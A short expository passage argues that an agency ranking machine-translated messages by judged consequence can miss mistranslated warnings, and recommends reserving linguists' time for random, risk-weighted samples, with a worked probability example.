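Ranking by consequence can miss serious errors because somebody has to judge the consequence from the English translation. If a program translates a warning as small talk, the message will get a harm score of 1. The agency should therefore reserve some of its linguists' time for messages picked at random, mostly from places or groups where a missed warning would be worst. If one message in 20 contains a serious error, a random sample of 30 has about a 79 per cent chance of including at least one. The chance of catching one particular missed warning among thousands of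 messages is much smaller, so the agency would mainly use the sample to learn which languages its translation program handles badly and where to send its linguists next.
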